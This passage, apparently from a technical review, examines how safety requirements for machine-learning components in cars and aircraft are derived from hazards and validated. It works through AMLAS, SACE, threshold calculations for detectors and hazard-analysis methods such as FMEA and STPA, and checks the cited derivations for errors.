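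AMLAS offers two common ways to validate model requirements. Experts in the field can review the documents and judge whether a model that met the requirements would make the system safe. The team can also simulate the system with a component that meets the requirements. If a simulated car crashes even though its detector makes no more mistakes than the requirement allows, the requirement is at fault. However, the result depends on whether the team scatters those mistakes or bunches them together.

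In an assurance argument, the developers of the hospital algorithm would have had to justify using cost as a measure of need for care, much as they would under Jakeman and colleagues' recommendations. AMLAS also requires the team to validate that choice, although a hurried reviewer might still have accepted the argument that sicker patients usually cost more.

### The stop-sign example

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must obey traffic signs, focusing on the learned component that detects stop signs in camera images. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction and hit something. The team first sets an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one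 sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so the team uses the frame rate and the design of the car's decision software to work out how many frames need a correct detection. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine how early those detections must come.

This reasoning leads to the first of three safety requirements for the component:

- **SR1:** The detector must correctly detect and locate any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.
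- **SR2:** In each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists must be below 1%.
- **SR3:** The detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. SR3 prevents the car from reacting to signs meant for other traffic, such as vehicles leaving a motorway.

The example gives no figures for the intermediate steps, so a reader cannot recalculate the 95% or the 80 metres, but it shows which assumptions they depend on. If the car brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it needs v²/6 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. 80 metres is then enough at speeds up to about 49 mph, but stopping from 60 mph takes 120 metres. If the manufacturer later allowed the car onto faster roads, a detector could meet SR1 and still detect the sign too late for a comfortable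 stop.

In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one model requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They also require the model to maintain this score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are partly hidden or damaged.

Mean average precision is a standard score for detectors that draw a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object they find. A tester compares each box with the labelled one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. If the ratio reaches a chosen minimum, often 0.5, and the detector has named the right kind of object, the detection counts as correct. The detector also gives each box a confidence value. As the tester lowers the confidence needed for a box to count, recall r rises because the detector finds more of the signs, and precision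 p usually falls because more of its boxes are wrong. Average precision is the area under the curve that results:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

Mean average precision is the mean of this area over all kinds of object. If stop signs are the only kind, it equals AP. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90.

### Does the chain hold?

The wording of SR1 leaves it unclear whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all the frames together. Suppose a test drive passes 100 stop signs, and the camera records 40 frames of each within 80 metres. A detector that recognises 95 of the signs in every frame and misses the other five in every frame is right in 3,800 of 4,000 frames, or 95%. If the tester pools the frames, the detector passes, but the car drives through one stop sign in twenty. Recording many frames of a sign helps only if the misses in different frames are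 largely independent, and a sign behind a branch may stay hidden all the way to the junction. Applying the 95% to each sign would solve this problem.

SR2 has the same weakness if the tester measures it over all frames. A detector that mistakes a billboard for a stop sign for five seconds in every ten minutes is wrong in only 0.8% of frames, but it could make the car brake in traffic six times an hour.

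The model requirement introduces further gaps, because average precision does not account for how far away a sign is or whether it is on the planned path. For example, suppose two detectors that never raise false alarms are tested on a set in which stop signs appear 1,000 times. In 400 of these cases, the sign is on the planned path and within 80 metres.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
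| Signs found on the path within 80 metres | 300 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Other signs found | 600 of 600 | 400 of 600 |
| Average precision (at least 0.90 required) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate under SR1 (95% required) | 75% | 100% |

Detector A meets the model requirement and would be dangerous. Detector B fails it, although it finds every sign that matters for SR1.

Average precision can also hide false alarms, because it depends on how many of the test images contain a sign. Suppose a detector finds the sign in all 900 images that have one and reports a sign in 5 of the 100 images that have none. Its precision is 900/905, or 99.4%, and its average precision is well above 0.90. But it raises false alarms on 5% of the images without a sign, five times the limit in SR2, and most frames on real roads contain no stop sign.

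SR3 is difficult to check with intersection over union, which measures overlap within an image, because the requirement concerns metres on the road. Suppose the car judges distance from a sign's apparent size, and the detector draws a box 10% too wide and 10% too tall around a sign 80 metres away. Intersection over union is 1/1.1², or 0.83, which is well above the usual minimum. But the car would place the sign at 80/1.1, or 73 metres, an error of about 7 metres. The same mistake at 10 metres would cause an error of 0.9 metres, which SR3 allows.

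Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, explain how distances in the world correspond to regions of the image, and justify the list of weather and lighting conditions. A reviewer would therefore know where to look for most of these gaps. For SR3, they propose showing that a box with too little overlap to meet the model requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. That would establish that the metric is no stricter than necessary, but safety depends on the converse, that any box which breaks the 1.2-metre limit also has too little overlap.

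The example also falls short of York's own advice. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance, and in the 2021 guidance Hawkins and colleagues warn against using generic performance measures and relying too heavily on any one of them. Later stages offer some protection. When the team chooses between trained models in stage 4, it compares their performance on SR1 and SR2, which would rule out Detector A. In stage 6, it has to show that the model still satisfies all three requirements on the car's own hardware. But it does this by repeating the earlier verification, so the gap would remain if that verification only measured average precision.

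### Leaving out the translation

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has the same first stage as AMLAS. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 timesteps in zones that could damage its cargo, and keep the probability of hitting an obstacle to about 0.1. The limit of 20 came from a hazard analysis, which found a substantial risk to the cargo at around that total.

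Imrie and colleagues decide that these requirements need no translation because the learned component controls the whole vehicle. Their reasoning has some merit, since the component's behaviour is almost the same as the vehicle's. But the developers still have to turn the requirements into tests and a reward, and in the example both differ from what the requirements specify.

In 1,000 trials, the vehicle spent an average of 15.94 timesteps per mission in unsafe zones, and the developers counted this as a pass. But the requirement limits each mission, and a mission that breaks the limit spends at least 21 timesteps in those zones. With an average of 15.94, up to about 76% of missions could have broken the limit (15.94/21 ≈ 0.76). The true share may be far smaller, but it can't be calculated from the average alone.

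The reward has a similar problem. The vehicle loses 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone, so the penalty for the twenty-first timestep is the same as for the first, and the reward does not reflect the limit.

The verification team also wrote the requirements as formulas for a program that calculates the probability of each outcome from a mathematical model of the vehicle. The printed formulas have the states for arriving and colliding mixed up, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results, 60.4% arrivals and 5.8% collisions, suggest that only the printed version is wrong. A reviewer might catch this kind of mistake by comparing each formula with the requirement behind it.

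In 250 trials that started close to the obstacle, the vehicle reached its destination only 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.48 timesteps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues advise the team to revisit its training and testing plans. They also recognise that poor vehicle behaviour can be a sign that the requirements lack detail.

### What AMLAS takes as given

AMLAS relies on someone else's hazard analysis. Its stage 1 diagram includes an assumption, A1.1, that the system safety process has identified the safety requirements that apply to the component. According to the 2021 guidance, the safety case for the whole system has to support this assumption with evidence. If it doesn't, a team can defend every translation of those requirements and still have the wrong requirements.

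The method does give teams ways to report problems back. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires teams to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report these to the people responsible for the system. Paterson and colleagues also mention a team that had used AMLAS to assess a decision-support tool for prostate cancer. Deployment revealed hazards that the design work had missed, such as a correct diagnosis accompanied by an incompletely marked map of the tissue, and the team reopened its hazard analysis. So in that project, A1.1 had been false at the design stage.

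York's companion method, SACE, is meant to supply the argument that A1.1 needs. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts with the whole system. A team using the method describes and validates the operating conditions, then the hazardous scenarios that could arise in them, and then a set of system requirements that would make those scenarios acceptably safe. As engineers divide the design into smaller parts, they derive new requirements at each level and check that these preserve the intent of the level above. They have to explain why meeting a lower requirement satisfies the higher one, not just record that the two are linked. When the work reaches a learned component, the team can switch to AMLAS.

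To find hazardous scenarios, the team takes each decision the system makes and lists what might be in the environment, how the system might perceive it, and what the system could do. For example, a robot may meet an object in a corridor, fail to detect it, continue at the same speed and collide with it. The same exercise for Uber's car would have included a person crossing where the car's software did not account for pedestrians. SACE also suggests comparing the list of operating scenarios with data from systems already in use. Uber's operators had seen people crossing mid-block, so this comparison could have revealed the omission if anyone had recorded those encounters.

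SACE also asks engineers to analyse how the design might fail, using guidewords to prompt ideas. One suggested guideword is "intermittent", which points them to detections or classifications that come and go, as the classifications did in Tempe.

SACE does not fully discharge the assumption. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, and they rely partly on designs that can handle unexpected situations. They also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. They cite a UK Law Commission public consultation in which none of three proposed standards for self-driving cars won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The stop-sign example starts from a comparison with a careful and competent driver, so even its first number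 depends on an unsettled choice of standard.

The two methods leave a less obvious gap between them. SACE does not cover developing requirements for individual components, although a team could continue its level-by-level checks that far. AMLAS allocates requirements to the component in stage 1, but its first separate validation step comes in stage 2, where the team checks the model requirements against those component requirements. Unless someone takes responsibility for validating the figure of 95% within 80 metres, it could pass through both methods unvalidated.

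### Making the requirements part of the argument

Templates from Adelard, a London safety firm, include a claim about the requirements where AMLAS has an assumption. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote them for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They argue that meeting the requirements supports the claim that a system is safe only if the requirements capture everything that safety depends on. A team must therefore argue that its requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are clear, consistent and possible to check. Complete requirements cover all identified hazards and the relevant laws and policies. Valid requirements reduce the risk to a tolerable level, and as far below that as is reasonably practicable.

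A requirement can lack one of these properties without lacking the others. SR1 is not well-defined as long as a tester can choose whether to pool the frames. Uber's requirements were incomplete. The hospital algorithm's target was clear but was not a valid measure of who needed care.

Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same three tests to the learned component and count its training data and rewards among its requirements, so a label that cuts off part of a car is a badly defined requirement. Reviewers should also check whether the penalties in a reward are proportionate to the harm. That check would have given reviewers a reason to question the delivery vehicle's flat penalty of 0.1. The templates also use the assumption that pedestrians always use crossings as an example of how requirements can become invalid. The templates appeared almost three years after the crash in Tempe, so the example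 doesn't show that they would have prevented it.

The templates also allow for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim in the argument might be false. Some defeaters are grounds for believing the opposite of the claim, while others only cast doubt on it. For a claim that SR1 is adequate, a reviewer might write that all the missed frames could belong to the same few signs. The team would then have to answer with evidence, such as results for each sign, or change the requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the original claim. A team that writes only the justifications in AMLAS, which explain why a requirement should be acceptable, may never look for reasons why it isn't.

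The evidence for completeness is weaker. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a table that links each requirement to a known hazard, along with proof that suitably qualified people did the analysis. If the analysis missed a hazard, the table will not contain it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that, except in trivial cases, nobody can be certain that a set of requirements is complete. The people who reviewed the templates responded well to them, but the templates had not yet been applied to a specific vehicle when they were published.

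## Can a test threshold be traced back to a hazard?

The stop-sign example gives thresholds but not the steps between them. The lane-centring study by Shahbeigi and colleagues comes closer to a full calculation. AMLAS does not prescribe how to calculate a model requirement, and the study was an attempt to show how a team could. It gives figures at most stages between the hazard and the test, so a reader can redo parts of the calculation and see which assumptions matter most.

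### From a lane departure to 143 frames

The car in the study travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 69 mph), and the study does not cover overtaking or other manoeuvres. Shahbeigi and colleagues allocate to perception 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the 10⁻⁸ per hour permitted for the whole lane-centring function. Perception consists of image processing, the lane detector and a tracker that follows the markings over time. They based the allocation on published failure rates for components of autonomous vehicles.

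Perception fails if its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. When the markings disappear from view, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for up to 0.94 seconds. The matching limit for the detector is 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. The car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so successive images show almost the same piece of road.

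Shahbeigi and colleagues then write requirements for the detector in a fixed form. Each one names the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of frames it covers, the acceptable probability of failure and the confidence needed. A conventional requirement, such as that the detector shall output lane positions when markings are visible, leaves out most of this. Finally, they translate the component requirements into four model requirements that a developer can test:

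- The accuracy must be at least 0.889.
- The recall must be above 0.910.
- The precision must be above 0.995.
- The mean squared error of the correct detections must be below "0.66 m".

The component requirements limit how long errors may last, but none of the four model requirements does.

### How much depends on repeated errors

One wrong frame does little harm, because the tracker can compensate for it. The danger is a run of 143 wrong frames, and Shahbeigi and colleagues require the probability of such a run to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each frame were wrong with probability P, independently of the others, a run would have probability P¹⁴³. This equals 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ when P is about 0.86, so a detector could be wrong in six frames out of seven and still meet the limit. The result is absurd because the frames are not independent. If worn paint causes the detector to miss a marking, the same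 paint will usually still be in view in the next frame, 31 centimetres further on.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise this and treat two kinds of persistent failure differently. Some failures are systematic, for example because the training data had a gap, and can continue with certainty until someone fixes the cause. A limit on probability doesn't help with these, so developers have to eliminate them, and the team must go back through the safety process if validation finds any reproducible failure. Other failures persist because successive images resemble each other. For these, they assume that the probability of error grows by a factor of 1.05 over the run and calculate that P must be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973.

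They do not print the formula, but the following reconstruction reproduces their figure. The first frame is wrong with probability P, the second with probability 1.05P, the third with probability 1.05²P, and so on. Multiplying all 143 terms gives

P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where the exponent 10,153 is 143 × 142/2, the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to 142. The solution is P ≈ 0.027.

If they used this formula, it has a flaw. Starting from 0.027, the "probability" of an error passes 1 at the 76th frame and exceeds 27 by the last. Capping it at 1 raises the permitted P to about 0.24, so the flaw errs on the safe side by making the limit about nine times stricter than the model justifies.

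| Assumption about repeated errors | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Frames are independent | 0.86 |
| Risk grows by 5% per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 |
| Risk grows by 5% per frame, without a cap | 0.027 |
| Any error lasts for the whole run | 0.0000000006 |

Every row uses the same hazard, safety target and number of frames, but the results differ by a factor of more than a billion.

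A slightly different model shows why accuracy is a poor way to control this risk. Let r be the probability that another wrong frame follows a wrong one. The probability that all 143 frames in a given stretch are wrong is then P × r¹⁴², where P is the error rate. With an error rate of 0.111 (an accuracy of 0.889), r can be at most 0.874. Reducing the error rate to 0.027 raises that limit only to 0.883. But if r is 0.95, so that an average error lasts a fifth of a second, the error rate has to be below one in a million. A developer could therefore improve this car's safety more by shortening the errors than by making them less frequent.

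The safety target has much less influence on the permitted error rate. An hour of driving contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each had a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being wrong throughout, the risk per hour would be at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 320 times what perception is allowed to contribute. Correcting for this would tighten the limit for each stretch to about 1.9 × 10⁻¹², but would lower the permitted error rate in the capped model only from 0.24 to 0.20.

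The study also treats repeated frames inconsistently. It limits the share of frames without a detection to 0.798. This matches the solution of P⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which assumes that frames are independent. The growth formula used to get 0.027 would have given a limit of about 0.083.

### Evidence that errors persist

Other research supports the view that independence is the wrong assumption. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls the assumption unrealistic for complex detectors that update frequently. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how often the car detected the vehicle and how long detection losses lasted. More frequent detection prevented more collisions, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. Even at a low rate, the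 car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *The missing link* that no single correction for persistence would suit all conditions. In their example, a car waiting to turn left misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain interferes with the images, the errors may be independent from frame to frame, but if the oncoming vehicle has a reflective surface, the error will persist for as long as that vehicle is in view. Their template for a safety argument therefore requires a separate formula for each condition, linking the error rate per frame to the probability of a dangerous sequence.

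A team can also avoid the question by treating every error as dangerous, but the result may be useless. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the template to a car that approaches stopped vehicles. The tracker loses a vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash, but for simplicity they counted every miss in the critical region as a crash. The detector's miss rate there was about 0.23, and they assumed that the car travels at 40 km/h and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 80 per hour. With that simplification, their figures imply about 18 crashes an hour.

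If a crash required all 14 misses and the misses were independent, the same figures would imply about one crash in ten million hours. The true rate must lie between the two rates, and the miss rate alone cannot narrow the range. Salvi and colleagues were mainly interested in a monitor that detects unreliable conditions. They left a safety expert to decide whether the bound was acceptable, but an expert would learn little from a bound this loose.

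### A relaxed threshold and a wrong unit

Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that accuracy should be at least 0.973, but they set the requirement at 0.889. This allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the calculated limit of 2.7%. They say they balanced the calculated figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", and they regard 0.889 as a practical lower bound that still supports the safety target. The tracker's ability to extrapolate is presumably one of the mitigations. However, they don't state how much risk any mitigation removes, so readers can't check why the threshold is 0.889 rather than, say, 0.93 or 0.85.

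The relaxed threshold may well be defensible, because an error rate of 0.111 is below the capped model's limit of 0.24. That would have been a better reason for the change than the one given. The uncapped formula can't support the final requirement, because it produces a "probability" of about 4 × 10⁷⁸ at an error rate of 0.111.

The thresholds for recall and precision are also inconsistent with the calculation. Shahbeigi and colleagues derived them from the stricter limit of 2.7%, but a detector can meet both thresholds and still exceed that limit. If 1,000 frames each contain a marking and each frame counts as one case, a detector with a recall of 0.910 misses the marking in 90 of them, so it is wrong at least 9% of the time. The two thresholds guarantee an error rate below 2.7% only if the detector correctly finds a marking in no more than about a quarter of all frames, which would be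 unusual on a highway.

The other weak point is the unit of the mean squared error. Squaring an error in metres gives square metres, so a limit of "0.66 m" has no clear meaning. If Shahbeigi and colleagues meant 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be as large as √0.66, or 0.81 metres, which exceeds the 0.66 metres of error allowed for perception. If they meant the square of 0.66 metres, the limit should be 0.44 square metres. They say they chose this metric because it penalises large deviations, and that the threshold matches the requirement on sideways position.

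Even with the unit corrected, an average, like accuracy, does not reveal an unbroken run of errors. If a detector is exactly right in 1,856 of 2,000 frames and wrong by 2.4 metres in the other 144, which are consecutive, its mean squared error is 0.41 square metres and it passes on either reading of the threshold.

Shahbeigi and colleagues say they left out the full derivations for lack of space and will publish them in follow-up work, which may explain the choice of 0.889 and correct the unit. The published version already shows enough of the reasoning for people outside the project to find these problems. They could not have found them in a bare list of four thresholds, even though it would have looked precise.

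### An alert for taxiing aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a more complete derivation for an aircraft on the ground. A neural network checks camera images for No Entry signs at an airport, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a failure of the alert as minor. Aviation guidance permits minor failures a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

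The assessment allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses, a tenth of what the hourly limit allows over an average four-hour flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the component may miss each one with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The next step converts this into a limit for single images. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second). At that speed, it covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react. The brakes can slow it by 6 m/s², so stopping takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system analyses 12 images in that time, which suggests a rate of about ten per second.

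The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image is a miss with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. In terms of an ordinary test metric, the network needs a recall of at least 0.9.

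Pai also calculates that a tester needs 26,393 independent images to have a 99.9% probability of estimating the miss rate to within 0.012, which is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. Successive frames from one video would not count as independent because they are too similar.

Pai explicitly assumes that the camera works and is properly calibrated, that no data are corrupted in transit, that image processing introduces nothing harmful, and that nothing else in the scene could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. The calculation covers only situations in which a sign is present. It also treats the 12 images as independent, although Pai acknowledges that they are not, since they come from one video of one scene.

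He defends the assumption by saying that he uses it only to set the requirements. Testers have to verify the component with realistic, correlated images and may not rely on the formula. He also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, but this is true only if the images are independent. If all 12 images succeeded or failed together, the limit for each would be 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times stricter than 0.1.

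The failure rate can also exceed the limit in a less extreme case. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in 90% of images, while it misses other signs in about 9% of images. Its overall miss rate is 0.1, so it has the required recall of 0.9. But it will leave nearly all the faded signs unconfirmed, so its failure rate per sign is about 1%, fifty times the limit.

Testers who applied Pai's rule about verification would catch this, because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign is itself a requirement they have to check. But this would take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the component meets the limit, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a failure. The recall of 0.9 is a useful target for developers, but a tester who checked only recall would not know whether the system was safe.

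A written derivation can expose a mistake, as it did in this example. Pai adapted the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and found that the paper had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. But an alert can also be missing when all the equipment is available, because the network has not recognised the sign. Pai therefore redrew the fault tree, the diagram that shows how failures combine.

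Pai also criticised the statistics. Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and permitted a miss rate of 0.19 per image, using an approximation that Pai considers poorly justified. In Pai's formula, those values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, twice the limit. He could make both corrections because the earlier team had published its reasoning along with its result.

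### How common are such derivations?

Published examples of tracing a test threshold back to a hazard appear to be rare. In 2020, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* observed that researchers seldom discussed requirements for learned models in a way that could be traced to system safety. Hawkins and Shahbeigi also found little such work in their 2025 survey, which reviews a few attempts. One connects six kinds of model, including a hazard analysis and a safety case, in a table, but doesn't explain why the connected items belong together. Another replaces detailed requirements with the training data and the design of the network, but Hawkins and Shahbeigi found too little detail to judge whether it would work.

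Hawkins and Shahbeigi favour "satisfaction arguments", the kind of explanation that SACE requires between levels of a design. They also conclude that existing frameworks, including York's own, lack detailed guidance on how to write or assess requirements for learned components. Their survey is qualitative, so it doesn't measure what share of projects derive their thresholds from hazards. It covers published research, and companies may have unpublished derivations.

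The survey also leaves out some relevant work, including the template by Salay and colleagues and *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022). The latter derives an error rate for perception from a target for how often a vehicle may fail. A severe perception error causes a failure only if it coincides with a dangerous traffic situation, which the study estimates happens for 19.9% of such errors. Severe perception errors can therefore be allowed about five times as often as vehicle failures. The calculation assumes that misses do not depend on speed. According to the study, this may not hold entirely, because misses further away start to matter when the car goes faster.

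Even with these additions, the list is short. Pai (2025) and Shahbeigi and colleagues (2025) each present their study as the first of its kind. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues also argue that a network's accuracy and the data behind it have to be connected to the hazards of the whole aircraft. Their example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after landing. None of these derivations comes from a product in service.

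### What the calculation takes as given

To check a model against a derived threshold, a tester compares the model's answers with labels that someone else supplied. Hawkins and Shahbeigi cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Lane markings are probably easier to label than web pages, but a precision of 0.995 means little if more than one label in 200 is wrong, and neither 2025 derivation allows for labelling errors.

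The thresholds also depend on which hazards the calculation includes. Pai's calculation leaves out false alerts, although his fault tree includes them, and he warns that this makes the requirements too optimistic. A network that found every real sign but also reported one in every empty image would meet all ten of his requirements, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Because Pai says what he excluded, readers know that the requirements are incomplete and can ask for the missing part.

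Checking the calculation would not reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. Suppose the lane-centring function could switch itself off in a bend while the driver was looking elsewhere, and the hazard analysis had missed this. The calculation would still go from 10⁻⁸ per hour to an accuracy of 0.889, with the same numbers at every step. Correcting the formula and the unit would make the thresholds better suited to keeping the car in its lane, but would not protect a driver who had to take over without warning.

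Salay and colleagues try to allow for unlisted hazards by reserving part of the permitted risk for them. They suggest basing the list on a US government catalogue of the situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the remaining 0.6% to estimate what the list leaves out. This puts an explicit estimate of the gap in the argument, which a reviewer can challenge. They point out that this approach assumes data on crashes caused by people apply to automated cars. A catalogue of human crashes is unlikely to include accidents that only a machine would cause, so a team still needs a hazard analysis that looks for them.

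## Which hazard analyses find missing requirements?

A threshold calculation can cover only the hazards that someone has already listed. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviews four methods that engineers use to compile such lists. Fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) date from the 1950s and 1960s, when most control systems were mechanical or electrical. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) dates from 2002, and its developers had software in mind.

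### How the four methods work

One example is a car with an automatic emergency brake. A camera takes 20 images a second, and a learned component looks for pedestrians in them. If it reports a pedestrian in the car's path in five images in a row, a controller brakes as hard as possible. The driver can also brake at any time.

An analyst who draws a fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to its causes. Suppose the event is that the car hits a pedestrian. This happens if the brakes fail (B). It also happens if the driver doesn't brake (D) and the emergency system doesn't either, because the detector misses the pedestrian (M) or the controller crashes (C). With multiplication for "and" and addition for "or", the tree becomes

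hit = B + D × (M + C) = B + DM + DC.

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the event. The analyst can see that the brakes are the only part whose failure alone is enough. But the analyst has to choose the event at the top, and Teikari points out that the method offers no guidance on that choice. This tree does not cover a crash in which the car brakes for no reason and a lorry hits it from behind. Someone would have to think of that event and draw a second tree for it.

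FMEA works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, asks how each one can fail, and traces the effect of each failure up to the whole system. The analyst then prioritizes the failures by rating their severity, their likelihood and the chance of detecting them. Teikari sees a similar weakness in FMEA, which doesn't help the analyst think of the ways a component can fail.

HAZOP came from the British chemical industry. A team describes what each part of the design should do, then applies a set of guide words to the description to produce possible deviations. For a component that should report pedestrians, "no" suggests a missed pedestrian, "late" a report that comes too late for the car to stop, and "other than" a pedestrian reported as a cyclist. The team, led by someone who knows the method well, then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

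STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four steps:

1. Define the losses that stakeholders will not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. Each hazard, turned round, becomes a constraint on the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what feedback comes back. A controller may be a program, a person or a whole team.
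3. Ask of every command when it would be unsafe. It may be missing when the system needs it, cause a hazard when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command, such as missing or misleading feedback.

### The emergency brake under STPA and FMEA

For the emergency brake, the loss is an injury to anyone inside or outside the car. One hazard is that the car is too close to a pedestrian to stop, and another is that it brakes hard for no reason with traffic close behind. The driver and the controller both command the brakes, and the detector supplies the controller's feedback. An analysis of the command "brake hard" might give the following results.

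| Type of unsafe command | Unsafe command | Possible scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No braking with a pedestrian in the path | The detector misses every fifth image, so it never reports five in a row | Brake after four detections in any five images |
| Causes a hazard | Hard braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind | The detector mistakes a poster for a pedestrian | Limit false alarms that last long enough to trigger the brakes |
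| Wrong time | Braking starts too late to stop | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the controller still waits for five images | Limit the time from first sight of a pedestrian to braking |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes with a pedestrian in front of the bumper | The pedestrian is now too close for the camera to see | Hold the brakes until the driver takes over |

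No part fails in the last scenario. The detector correctly reports no pedestrian in the image, and the controller releases the brakes as designed. But the designers never required the controller to distinguish a pedestrian who has left the road from one who has dropped out of view.

An FMEA of the same car might produce this table:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
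| Camera | Sends no image | No emergency braking | Warn the driver when images stop |
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian in one image | Braking starts up to 0.25 seconds later | Minimum recall |
| Detector | Reports a pedestrian who isn't there in one image | None, because the controller needs five | Minimum precision, with low priority |
| Controller | Program freezes | No emergency braking | Restart the program automatically |
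| Brakes | Lose pressure | Car can't stop | Check the pressure at start-up |

The FMEA covers the hardware better. An STPA analyst would consider a frozen program or a loss of brake pressure only in step 4, and might not go into as much detail. But FMEA handles the detector poorly because it considers failures one at a time. A single missed image restarts the controller's count and delays braking by at most a quarter of a second, which seems tolerable. A detector that misses every fifth image has a recall of 80%, and with this controller the car would never brake. An experienced analyst could enter "misses images at regular intervals" as a failure and arrive at the same requirement as the STPA analyst, but would have to think of it unprompted.

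FMEA also has a more basic limitation for finding wrong requirements, because analysts usually judge whether a component has failed against its specification. If the people who labelled the training images marked only people on foot, a detector that ignores a wheelchair user meets its specification, and an analyst who relies on the specification has no failure to record. The STPA analyst starts from injuries to anyone, and might notice that "anyone" in step 1 has become "pedestrian" in step 2. However, none of the four steps specifically requires checking the labels.

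### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours for the analysis, at the end of which the group agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

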